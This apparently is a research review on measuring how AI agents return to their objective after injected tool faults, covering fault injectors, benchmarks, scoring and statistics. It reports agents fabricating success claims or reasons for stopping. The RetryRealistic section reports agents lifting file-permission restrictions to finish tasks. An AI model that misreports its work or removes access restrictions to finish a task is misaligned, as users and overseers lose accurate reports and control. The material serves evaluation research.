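1. A language model picks tools from a library of 270 and joins them into a task graph. Each node is a tool call, and each arrow carries the output of one call into the input of another. The graph has no loops.
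2. The software groups tools, or chains of tools, that do the same job, and from these groups it lists every valid route through the task. The shortest is the default route.
3. A language model turns the graph into an ordinary request, such as asking for Apple's share price in euros. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers keep the task only if the two graphs match.

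The tasks come in four levels of complexity, with 100 tasks at each.

| Level | Alternatives | Average length in steps | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | One tool can replace another tool or a short chain of tools | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | One chain of tools can replace another chain | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such choices in the same task | 11.0 | 6 |

The routes are averages across each level. C4 tasks are also about twice as long as C1 tasks, so a drop at C4 could come from length as well as branching.

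Each task then runs in five versions, one clean and four with a fault, for 2,000 in all. The four faults combine explicit or implicit with transient or permanent:

- An explicit transient fault returns a message such as "too many requests", and the agent should try again.
- An explicit permanent fault returns a message such as "tool permanently removed", and the agent should take another route or, at C1, stop and explain.
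- An implicit transient fault corrupts only the first reply. The agent has to notice this and repeat the call.
- An implicit permanent fault corrupts every reply from that tool, so the agent has to notice and then go elsewhere.

In the explicit versions, the message usually shows whether a retry could help, and they partly test whether the agent reads error codes properly. In the implicit versions, the agent has to work out for itself whether a retry could help. The false replies fall into nine types, including violations of physics, internal contradictions, answers to a different question and missing fields. A careful reader could spot most of these errors in the reply itself or by comparing it with common knowledge, whereas many of Kraishan's shifted numbers would look normal.

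Zhu and colleagues choose the error message or false reply for each task and fault type in advance, so every model receives the same one. This prevents a model from doing better because it happened to get an easier fault, although each model's output still varies from run to run.

When a task can be done with alternative tools, an agent may miss a fault fixed to one of them. Suppose the airline agent can move a booking with either of two tools and the experimenter breaks the first. An agent that happens to choose the second can succeed without showing whether it can recover. ToolMaze therefore attaches the fault to the whole group of alternatives. Whichever one the agent calls first becomes faulty, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck. The others keep working, so at C2 and above the agent always has an alternative. At C4 the rule applies separately at each branching point, so one run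 can contain several faults.

A permanent fault at these levels is better evidence about an agent's goals than a temporary timeout, because a script that only retries can't get past a permanent fault. The script would need a line that specifies the right substitute. Someone could write that line, though, and a model may have learned the substitution from similar cases in training.

### Simulated and real surroundings

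ToolMaze's tools are simulations that look up their answers in fixed tables. A few also track simple changes, so a calendar stops offering a slot once the agent has booked it. The same call therefore gives the same result in every run, without interference from an outside network. However, the agent can do only what the designers provided for.

Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic to be closer to a working computer. Its agents use real files, SQLite databases, a local web server, and a command line restricted to 24 commands. There are 30 tasks, and each run starts in a fresh directory. For each task, the researchers specify which tool the fault targets and, optionally, text that the tool's input must contain. The fault occurs on the first matching call, and later calls follow the rule for that fault type.

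Only three of the nine fault types come from the real environment: a refusal by the operating system to open a file, and two kinds of web server error. The injector imitates the rest, for example by returning the message that SQLite gives when a database is locked. This difference affects how an agent can recover. If the injector makes the file-reading tool fail, an agent may still be able to read the file from the command line, but if the operating system refuses access, that fails too.

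A real file system also lets agents make repairs that the experimenter didn't have to script. The standard set-up stopped agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed it in an extra experiment, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Whether this is a good recovery depends on why access to the file was blocked. The agent may need the file for its task, but removing a restriction to finish a task could be exactly the behaviour that safety researchers worry about. Experimenters have to decide beforehand which routes are acceptable, and in a real environment an agent is more likely to find one they didn't think of.

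### Conditions for a fair test

Xu and colleagues use a separate language model to check each perturbed task before accepting it. The edit must change only its intended target and leave the goal the same, the right outcome must still be reachable, and the task must still run. If a version fails any check, they reject it and generate a new one.

In one of their tasks, the agent has to work out how much value a company gains by buying another, which requires the buyer's trading multiple of 17.1. The researchers deleted this number from notes carried over from an earlier conversation but left the correct answer, $5,871.6 million, unchanged. The agent could still find the number in a slide deck, where it appeared twice, or ask the user for it, which the scoring rules allowed.

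Some of the faults Jia and colleagues used break the condition that the goal stays the same. One changes "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately", which removes the original goal from the request. Another asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 and adds that the discount must not exceed $5. The researchers treat this as a contradiction, though many programmers would read it as a discount with a cap. Tests like these can show how a system handles poor instructions, but not whether it returns to its objective, because the objective has changed or become unclear.

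The problem is sharpest in a test called Blind Trust. In a system that answers questions about tables, one agent judges another's answers. The researchers told the judge to accept those answers without checking, then planted errors in them. Of the tasks the system could solve without the fault, it still solved 6% with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3, which often disobeyed and checked anyway. This result counts against GPT-5's reliability, but it is poor evidence that GPT-5 was less committed to its assigned goal, because it was following its instructions.

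An agent's general instructions about handling problems can also influence how it responds to a disruption. Kraishan instructed agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. Zhu and colleagues tested each model with and without instructions that warned that tools may fail and advised what to do. When an agent has been told to persist and returns to its goal after a disruption, some of its persistence may come from following that instruction.

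### Runs that never meet the fault

A planned fault has no effect if the agent never reaches it. In Kraishan's experiment, timeouts and false values could affect almost any call, and they occurred in 99% and 97% of runs, respectively. The missing tool and the renamed parameter required the agent to call one particular tool, and they occurred in only 71% and 74% of runs. Kraishan had chosen that tool from the benchmark's reference solution to make the call likely.

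A fault may also fire and change nothing. One of Kaynar and colleagues' faults cuts a result short, but in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, it had nothing to remove, for instance because the result had only one row. Across all fault types, the agent never made the call the fault was meant to affect in another 118 of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

Kaynar and colleagues kept all these runs in their results, whereas Kraishan left out the 226 in which the fault never fired. If the experimenter keeps them, ordinary successes count as recoveries from a fault the agent never encountered. Leaving them out creates a selection problem, because the agent's behaviour then determines which runs count. Kraishan acknowledges this limitation.

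A return rate that counts only the runs that reach the fault can mislead, as an invented example shows. Two airline agents each attempt 20 easy and 20 hard reservations, with the fault on the tool that changes bookings. The first agent reaches that tool every time and recovers in 16 easy and 8 hard cases, so its return rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. The second reaches the tool in all the easy cases but gets lost before reaching it in 15 of the hard ones. It recovers in 15 easy and 2 hard cases, so its return rate is 17 out of 25, or 68%. The second agent has the higher rate, although among runs that reached the tool it recovered equally often in hard cases (40%) and less often in easy ones (75% versus 80%).

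ToolMaze's rule reduces this problem by making the fault follow the agent's choice, but an agent that gives up before it reaches the group of alternatives still never encounters the fault. Replaying a recorded run, as Mazumder and Lia do, also helps, because the agent sees the same replies as before until the fault. Experimenters can also compare models only on tasks where all of them reached the fault. They should filter the clean runs the same way, for example by including only runs that called the reservation tool if the disrupted runs were limited to those.

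### Testing the injector

An injector is software and can have faults of its own. Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to confirm that:

- clean runs contain no injected fault
- each fault fires exactly once, and no earlier than planned
- a false value differs from the true one but has the same type, and the stored data stay intact
- the same inputs always produce the same fault

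A check like the third would catch a fault that had nothing to damage, as with the shortened results that had only one row. The check needed an exception for true results that were empty, where the injector put in a placeholder. This happened in two of the 374 runs with false values that Kraishan analysed.

MCP-Injector includes a null fault that passes every reply through unchanged, so experimenters can check whether the injector itself affects the agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injector that records each fault it fires in a separate file, so researchers don't have to infer from the agent's behaviour whether the fault took place. Mazumder and Lia reran 36 of their scenarios with the same recorded replies and got identical pass or fail results each time.

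When a language model writes the faults, the experimenter has to check them too. Jia and colleagues report that 99% of their injections worked. In the other 1%, the model wrote a malformed fault, and the researchers reran those cases.

### The flight example, set up as an experiment

For the airline agent, the experimenter could attach the fault to the first call to any tool that changes a reservation. The injector lets the change go through in half the runs and blocks it in the other half, but returns the same timeout message in every run. The agent can't tell from the message whether the database holds the Thursday flight or the Tuesday one, so it has to reread the reservation to find out. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the database and the same customer request.

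In a permanent version, every further attempt with that tool also times out. The experimenter must then make sure that another route exists, such as cancelling the booking and making a new one, and that the airline's policy allows it. If there is none, the correct ending is to tell the customer that the flight has not changed. In an implicit version, the tool reports success while the booking stays on Tuesday, and the agent needs a working lookup tool to discover this.

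Whether the fault comes early or late also affects what happens to the customer if the agent gives up. If the seat search fails at the start, the customer still has the Tuesday flight. If the fault comes after the agent has cancelled that flight to rebook, the customer is left without one.

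## How a return to the objective is scored

After a fault reaches the airline agent, the experimenter has to decide whether the agent returned to its objective. Papers count different things as recovery, such as a sensible next step after the fault, a correct database at the end of the run, or a correct answer to the user. An agent can achieve one of these without the others.

### What to record in each run

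Suppose the reservation tool times out. The experimenter can record six things about what follows.

| Outcome | In the flight example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent writes that the change may not have gone through | Its messages and reasoning |
| Changing course | It looks up the reservation instead of resending the change | The next tool call |
| Repeating the failed call | It resends the change again and again | The later tool calls |
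| Reaching the end state | The customer has one booking, on Thursday | The final database |
| Stopping honestly | It tells the customer it could not change the flight | The final message and the database |
| Asserting a false result | It tells the customer the flight has changed when it has not | The final message and the database |

Kraishan counts a change of course when the first call after the fault uses a different tool or different inputs from the failed call. Repetition means three or more calls in a row to the same tool, even if the inputs vary. An agent that tries the reservation tool with three different date formats therefore meets both definitions. Neither behavior is good or bad in itself, since the best move after a brief timeout may be to send the same call again.

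An agent can also notice a problem without acting on it. In one case that Zhu and colleagues describe, a model recognised that a tool's replies were corrupted and went on to the next tool anyway. Kraishan judges noticing from what the agent writes, so an agent that silently rechecks the reservation counts as not having noticed. The rate of noticing also needs to be compared with a baseline, since agents reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, where the call had worked.

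Kaynar and colleagues grade each run's final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. They count runs with no answer as honest failures, so an agent that ran out of steps gets the same grade as one that told the user what went wrong. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) divides false answers into claims of success (22.8% of responses under its baseline instructions) and invented details (28.3%). Its graders judged 74.9% of the responses useful, so a usefulness rating would have missed many of these errors.

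An agent that stops can still be dishonest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also counts cases where an agent withholds an answer but invents the reason, for example if the airline agent blamed a timeout on a nonexistent company policy.

### Checking the end state

A program can check the final database against a written condition. In Gupta's travel tasks, the program checks that the right flight has a confirmed reservation in the right passenger's name. The check accepts any route to that result, but it covers only the conditions written into it. One task asks for the cheaper of two flights from London to Paris, and the published check covers only that flight. An agent that booked the expensive flight by mistake after a fault, then booked the cheaper one too, would pass.

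Retries make such extra bookings more likely. Xu therefore keeps a separate record of how often each action took effect, and scores duplicates apart from recovery. With one safeguard switched off, no action took effect twice after a crash, but in all 100 relevant cases the harness couldn't establish whether the action had happened. Counting duplicates alone would have made that harness look perfect. For the airline agent, the condition should require exactly one reservation, on Thursday, and one charge.

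### ToolMaze's two scores

Zhu and colleagues score how the agent handled the fault separately from whether it completed the task. Their Perturbation Recovery Rate (PRR) is:

PRR = exposed runs in which the agent recovered / all exposed runs

An agent counts as recovering if it retries after a transient fault, takes another valid route, or stops when no valid route is left. Counting a justified stop is fair to an agent that has no way forward, but it means an agent can have a high PRR without consistently reaching its goal.

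PRR does not measure whether the agent completed the task. Under explicit transient faults, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a PRR of 75.1% but completed only 40.5% of the tasks. The faults explain little of that gap, because the model completed only 41.5% of the tasks without them. An agent can handle a timeout correctly and then fail at a later step for an unrelated reason. PRR is therefore closer to a measure of persistence, in the sense of resuming the task after a fault, than to a measure of task success.

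The second score, Recovery Cost, measures wasted effort. Let c be the number of tool calls from the first faulty reply to the end of the run, and c\* the smallest number that would have completed the task from there. Let s be 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. For each exposed run:

cost = 1 − s × c\* / max(c, c\*)

If success takes at least 4 calls and the agent succeeds with 10, the cost is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If it succeeds with 4, the cost is 0. A failed run has a cost of 1, regardless of how many calls it used. An average cost of 0.6 could therefore come from an agent that always succeeds but takes 10 calls, or from one that fails in 60% of runs and uses only 4 calls in the rest.

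Another problem with the published average is that it divides by all runs, and runs where the agent never met the fault count as 0. On the tasks with no alternative route and an implicit permanent fault, the published figures imply that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B met the fault in 78 of 100 runs and GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, in 93. Each completed one task. Their Recovery Costs were 0.77 and 0.92, which makes GLM-5.1 look clearly worse, but dividing by only the runs where the agent met the fault gives 0.99 for both.

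### The clean run as a reference

Kraishan compares the end state of a disrupted run with the end state that the same model reached on the same task without a fault. Agreement is the share of the clean run's state fields that the disrupted run reproduces:

A = matching fields / fields in the reference state

A model counts as having recovered only if its outcome in the disrupted run perfectly matches its outcome in the clean run (A = 1). Comparing the two runs avoids blaming the fault when a model can't do the task in the first place, but it also means that recovery doesn't require a correct outcome. For example, an airline agent that books Wednesday in the clean run has recovered only if it also books Wednesday in the disrupted run, whether or not Wednesday was the right day.

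The same model doesn't always reach the same end state, even without a fault. Kraishan compared pairs of clean runs and found that only 63.3% matched. The figure was 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, and 41.7% for three of the other five models. A disrupted run can therefore miss the reference state for reasons unrelated to the fault. Kraishan warns that comparing disrupted runs with a single clean run, without also comparing clean runs with each other, would have made three of the four faults look harmful when their results were within ordinary variation.

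An invented experiment shows how large the error can be. The experimenter schedules a fault in 200 runs, and it reaches the agent in 160 of them. Of those, 96 end in the reference state, a return rate of 60%. (Dividing by all 200 would give 48%, which treats 40 runs as failed recoveries from a fault they never met.)

Many of the other 64 runs might have failed to match even without the fault, because clean runs can also differ from one another. Suppose pairs of clean runs agree 63% of the time. About 101 of the 160 runs would then have matched without any fault, so the fault accounts for a net loss of about five matches. That loss could also be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the observed 60% would run from about 52% to 68%, which includes 63%.

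The comparison can also understate a fault's effect, because the outcome of the clean reference run varies too. Suppose Thursday is the right day, and the undisturbed agent books it 75% of the time and Wednesday 25% of the time. Two clean runs then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. If a fault lowers the chance of booking Thursday to 50%, agreement with a clean run falls to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 50%. The chance of the right booking has dropped by 25 points, but agreement has dropped by only 12.5. To measure the full drop, the experimenter could run the clean task several times and use the most common end state as the reference, or use a known correct state and report the clean success rate beside the rate under the fault.

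A simpler method is to compare success rates instead of individual runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define fault robustness as:

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

For an airline agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 clean runs and 11 of 20 runs with faults, R is 0.55/0.90, or 0.61. Capping R at 1 biases it slightly downward. If a fault has no effect, chance will sometimes put the accuracy with faults above the clean accuracy and sometimes below it. The cap reduces ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the average R is below 1.

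### Many runs of few tasks

The confidence interval in the invented experiment was calculated as if the 160 runs were independent. If the runs came from 20 tasks, they would not be independent, because runs of the same reservation task tend to have the same outcome, depending on how hard the task is.

Kraishan's 384 clean trials came from 24 tasks. Treating the trials as independent would give a 95% interval about 10 points wide around the 63.3% agreement. Kraishan instead used a bootstrap clustered by task, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the rate. The resulting interval, 53.1% to 73.2%, is twice as wide, so the 384 trials carry about as much information as 90 independent ones. If the interval in the invented experiment also doubled in width, it would run from about 45% to 75%.

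Running each task more times reduces a different source of error, the variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 trajectories from a coding benchmark and reports that success rates based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. Some of this variation remained when the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, was set to zero.

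Repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Gupta reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of a task. A return rate of 60% could come from an agent that always returns on 60% of tasks and never on the others, or from one that returns with 60% probability on every task. With k = 2, the first agent scores 60% and the second 36%. In the first case, the experimenter can look for what it is about the task that determines whether the agent returns, whereas in the second, much of the variation in outcomes is due to chance.

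### Runs that reach the step limit

Experimenters stop a run after a fixed number of steps, which may cut off an agent that is still returning to the objective. Kraishan stopped runs at 15 tool calls, Kaynar and colleagues at 20 steps, and Zhu and colleagues at 25. In Kraishan's experiment, 27% of all trials and 23.2% of clean trials ended at the limit. Since a fault usually uses extra calls, the limit affects disrupted runs more than clean ones.

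Leaving out unfinished runs doesn't solve this. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of the agent configurations it tested finished a task in some repeated runs but not in others. A ranking based only on completed runs can therefore depend on which runs happened to finish.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, is a better method. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied it to a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. The researchers recorded when each agent took the small reward. If an agent never took it, they treated the run as censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. Agents waited 16.5 steps on average, counting up to the 20-step limit.

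The same method could measure how long an agent takes to return to the objective, with the return as the event. Suppose a fault occurs in 100 runs. The agent returns to the objective on the next call in 40 of them, and on the call after that in 15 of the remaining 60. The chance of returning is 40% at the first call and 25% at the second, so the share of runs without a return after two calls is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%. Repeating this multiplication for each later call gives a Kaplan–Meier curve of that share. A run that reaches the limit while the agent is still trying is removed from the calculation at that point, rather than counted as a failure.

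Runs that the agent has ended should be counted separately from censored runs. If the agent has told the customer that it can't make the change, or has falsely claimed to have made it, more calls would not produce a return. Treating such a run as censored assumes that it was as likely to return as the others, which inflates the estimated return rate. Statisticians call these endings competing events.

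### How far to trust a model judge

A program can check a database, but deciding whether the agent noticed a problem or made up an answer requires reading its messages. In most of these experiments, another language model, called a judge, reads them.

Kaynar and colleagues asked two judges to sort 216 runs into behavioural categories such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The judges chose the same category for 67% of the runs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

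κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.58, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 21% agreement. When the same judges compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91. Kaynar and colleagues therefore used the comparison with known answers for their results.

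Both judges were Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes and agree on a wrong label. Kraishan instead compared a judge with a human reader, who labelled 100 trials. The first version had three categories: the agent did not react, it acknowledged the problem, or it noticed something odd and explained it away. Kappa was only 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, the human chose "acknowledged" and the judge chose "explained away". Merging those two categories raised kappa to 0.69.

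The merged version is good enough for measuring how often agents notice faults. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that admits the booking may have failed from one that finds a reason to ignore the warning, and that difference matters for studying goals.

Automated judges can do better with a narrower task. Bogdanov and colleagues had a judge use seven categories to classify agents' stated reasons for giving in, and its labels agreed with a human audit at a kappa of 0.83. The judge read only the short passage before each decision, and the researchers had developed the categories by labelling examples themselves.

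### Time to return and the route taken

Two agents with the same return rate can behave differently. Suppose each gets the customer onto the Thursday flight in 60 of 100 disrupted runs. The first returns within two calls or tells the customer it has failed. The second sometimes needs 15 calls, and in 30 of its 40 unsuccessful runs it is still trying when it reaches the limit. A higher limit would help only the second agent. A company might prefer the first because its customers get a quick answer, while a researcher studying persistence would want to know about the second.

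*MTTR-A* (2025) divides the time to recovery into detecting the problem, deciding what to do and carrying it out. For the airline agent, a long delay before it rereads the reservation suggests that it didn't know the change had failed, while a long delay afterwards suggests that the repair was difficult. The paper recommends the median as well as the mean, because a few very slow recoveries can raise the mean a lot. If the median covers only runs that returned to the objective, a stricter step limit will make it look better by excluding slow recoveries.

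Kraishan measures extra effort as the number of steps in a disrupted run minus the average for the same model's clean runs of that task. An agent that gives up right after the fault may take fewer steps than in a clean run, which would make its extra effort negative, so this measure should be reported with the return rate. Gupta reports both but counts recoveries per fault instead of per run. One type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults with 1.2 extra calls per fault, and another from 35 of 52 with 1.8. Gupta counts only explicit errors as faults encountered, so these rates don't show whether the agents recovered from silently altered results.

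The route can be scored by how much it differs from a clean run. Rabanser and colleagues compare two sequences of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose the airline agent normally looks up the reservation, searches for seats, changes the booking and looks up the reservation again. After a timeout, it looks up the reservation and repeats the change before the final lookup. This adds two actions, making a sequence of six, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. In repeated runs of the same task, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in their order. The distance after a fault therefore needs a clean-run baseline, as the end state does.

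The order of actions can also show whether the agent was responding to the state of the booking, for example if it reread the reservation before resending the change. Routes also provide information about failures. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabricated answers were less common in runs where the agent had retried a visibly failing call several times.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a label for the final outcome doesn't record when a run could no longer be saved, or whether the agent missed a chance to save it. Suppose the airline agent cancels the Tuesday flight and only then finds that the last Thursday seat has gone. If the seat was still available when the agent first encountered the fault, the experimenter should look for the missed chance in the calls before the cancellation. The agent's actions after the seat had gone can't show whether it would have returned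 to the objective if it still could.

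## What agents do when a tool fails

Kraishan ran 1,920 trials to measure separately how often agents notice a fault, change their next step and get back to the task. The 24 tasks included managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Each trial had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a returned value altered without any error message.

The six models came in three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it acts, and a model from the same family that doesn't. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. All date from 2025 or earlier.

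### Noticing a fault and returning from it

| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message, and the rate was almost the same for all three types of error. They noticed 58.8% of the altered values. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and altered values, because both usually came at the second step. Some of that 58.8% probably isn't real detection, because agents often reported a problem when the call had worked.

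Only the missing tool clearly lowered the return rate, to 39.9%, compared with 63.3% agreement between clean runs. The most likely cause is the loss of the tool itself, not the fault's late timing or the many runs it never reached, because the renamed parameter had both of those problems and its return rate was 59.2%.

The return rate for altered values may overstate how well agents recover from faults. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it reports but not what it does to the environment. If the airline agent sees a fare 30% too high, it may quote the wrong price and still book the right seat. Its end state then matches that of the clean run because the fault never affected the booking.

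Agents rarely got stuck in loops. They called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but usually with different inputs. They called it with identical inputs at least three times in a row in under 2% of trials.

Overall, agents were about as likely to return from a fault whether or not they noticed it (55.6% of trials when they did, 55.7% when they didn't). These figures combine all types of fault, and altered values were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to return from. Within each type of fault, the odds of returning were about 1.5 times as high for agents that noticed. When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, which could be due to chance.

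The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their return rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. Much of the pattern comes from Qwen3, whose reasoning version noticed faults 16.6 points less often and changed its next action 17.8 points more often. Kraishan suggests that extended reasoning helps a model come up with another action more than it helps it check a result. Alternatively, a reasoning model may notice a problem in its private reasoning and act on it without mentioning it, which the judge would not count as noticing.

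### Repeating a call and finding another route

After a timeout, the airline agent may only need to resend its request, but after losing the reservation tool it has to find another route, as Romeo does when he climbs the wall. Finding a new route is better evidence that the outcome is guiding the agent, because an agent can handle every timeout with the same retry rule but needs a different substitute for each lost tool. Finding a new route also takes more ability, so an agent that fails may still be trying to reach the goal.

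In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues tested both kinds of return on the same tasks. The table gives the share of tasks agents completed under the standard prompt, which doesn't mention that tools may fail.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
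| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

A temporary error lowered the completion rate by less than two points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 70.0% to 67.3% for GPT-5.5, but by 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A permanent error at least halved the completion rate of every model in the table.

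How much a permanent error hurts depends on what the agent has to replace. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show this well, because temporary errors barely affected it at most levels of complexity:

| Way round a lost tool | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (C1) | 82% | 74% | 5% |
| Another tool or a short chain (C2) | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| A different chain of tools (C3) | 74% | 78% | 38% |
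| Several such choices (C4) | 49% | 48% | 28% |

The model's score fell six points when it lost a tool that had a direct substitute. It fell 36 points when the model had to replace one chain of tools with another, although the tasks were only about one step longer. GLM-5.1's score fell 10 and 51 points in the same two situations. These models can evidently swap one tool for another, but they often fail when the replacement takes several steps. That looks more like a limit on planning than a change in their goals.

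At C1, where the correct ending is to stop and explain, the nine models completed only 1% to 9% of tasks. These low rates don't show much about the models, because the standard prompt included an instruction to complete every part of the request and no advice about stopping. Skipping the broken step and doing the rest could be a reasonable reading of that instruction.

A permanent fault doesn't always block the task. Kaynar and colleagues tested agents using Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents gave correct answers in 58.6% of runs with a permanent "not found" error, which the injector imitates at a single tool, compared with 60.0% of runs with a timeout and 6.6% of runs in which the operating system refused access to a file.

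### Two opposite results for silent errors

ToolMaze's agents completed few tasks after a silent error, even when repeating the call once would have fixed it. Kraishan's agents reached their usual end state about as often with a fault as without one. The two studies tested different models, but they also introduced different errors. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues deliberately altered values that later tools needed, so an agent that used them carried the error into the rest of the task. Many of the values altered in Kraishan's study probably never affected a later action.

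Zhu and colleagues told the language model that wrote ToolMaze's errors to make them obvious, so the agents' worse performance was not due to well-hidden errors. Mazumder and Lia ran five agents through 120 faulty scenarios in July 2026, and the agents passed between 77 and 105 of them. Most of the failures came from agents confidently using wrong tool outputs.

### Model size

Zhu and colleagues also found that for every tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate without faults rose by 17.85 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.88. They conclude that larger models improve at ordinary tasks much faster than at recovering from faults.

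The fit uses six open-weight models from four developers, including three Qwen models. Zhu and colleagues do not state which prompt they used for it. Under the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B completed 41.5% of tasks without a fault and had an average recovery rate of 29.5%. Qwen3.5-397B, which is more than 11 times as large, completed 42.0% and had an average recovery rate of 29.6%. Size made almost no difference to either measure between these two models, so the upward slopes must come largely from differences between developers, whose models differ in much besides size.

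Averaging the faults together also makes the recovery line flatter. Silent errors make up half of the average, and none of the six models recovered from more than 13% of them under the standard prompt. An improvement in recovery from explicit errors would therefore raise a model's overall recovery rate by only half as much.

### The same error in a different place

The position of an error message in the conversation can change what an agent does next. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested six open models (7 to 35 billion parameters) on three kinds of error, each with its own correct response. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the input if the error identifies a bad one, and stop and tell the user if access is forbidden.

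When a temporary error appeared in the tool's reply, where agents normally find it, five of the six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. After the researchers removed the failed call from the conversation and restated the error in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

Llama-3.1-8B, the sixth model, already repeated the call in 98% of cases, but it had trouble stopping after errors that no retry could fix. With the failed call removed, it kept calling tools after these errors, including in all 60 cases where the message ended with an order not to call any tool again. When a new user message followed the failed call instead, it stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

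The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the original layout and in 2% with the failed call removed. When the researchers kept the failed call and added a new user message, it stopped in every case. The layout more likely affects what the model treats as the current request than how committed it is to its task. Studies that use different harnesses may therefore report different return rates for the same model and fault.

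### When the action may already have happened

A retry is safe only if the first attempt did nothing, or if a second attempt does no harm. If the airline agent's charge goes through but the reply is lost, and the agent resends the charge, the customer pays twice. Many payment services guard against this with an idempotency key, a label that the client sends with the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service does not repeat the charge.

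Xu replayed saved responses from models recorded as glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash. The simpler harnesses repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, and the full harness repeated none. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, the simpler harnesses duplicated every alert and ticket update, but never a change to a case's status, because the service rejected the second request once the status had changed. *UndoBench* (2026) also reports that duplication depended on the service. Naive retries duplicated the action in all 400 trials where neither a key nor a database rule prevented it.

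The harness also had to query the service afterwards to find out whether an action had taken place. The full harness did this, and in the follow-up on Linux it determined whether the action had happened in all 100 trials. It ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest harness, and when it couldn't save its record of an action, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, let nine models decide how to respond when a tool call failed. The six strongest were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, all tested in September 2026. When an action had taken effect but the reply was lost, these six duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated it in 18%.

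The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of runs where the first request was still on its way. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the first request went through as well. GPT-6 Astra did best, duplicating the action in 25% of these runs, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Grok 4.7.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem. In one version of the airline case, the charge is lost for good, and in another it is stuck in a queue. Until the queue clears, every check shows no charge in both versions. An agent that is sure to finish the task in the first version must eventually send the charge again. If the queue takes longer than that to clear, the same agent charges the customer twice in the second version. Only a known limit on the delay, or a key, prevents this.

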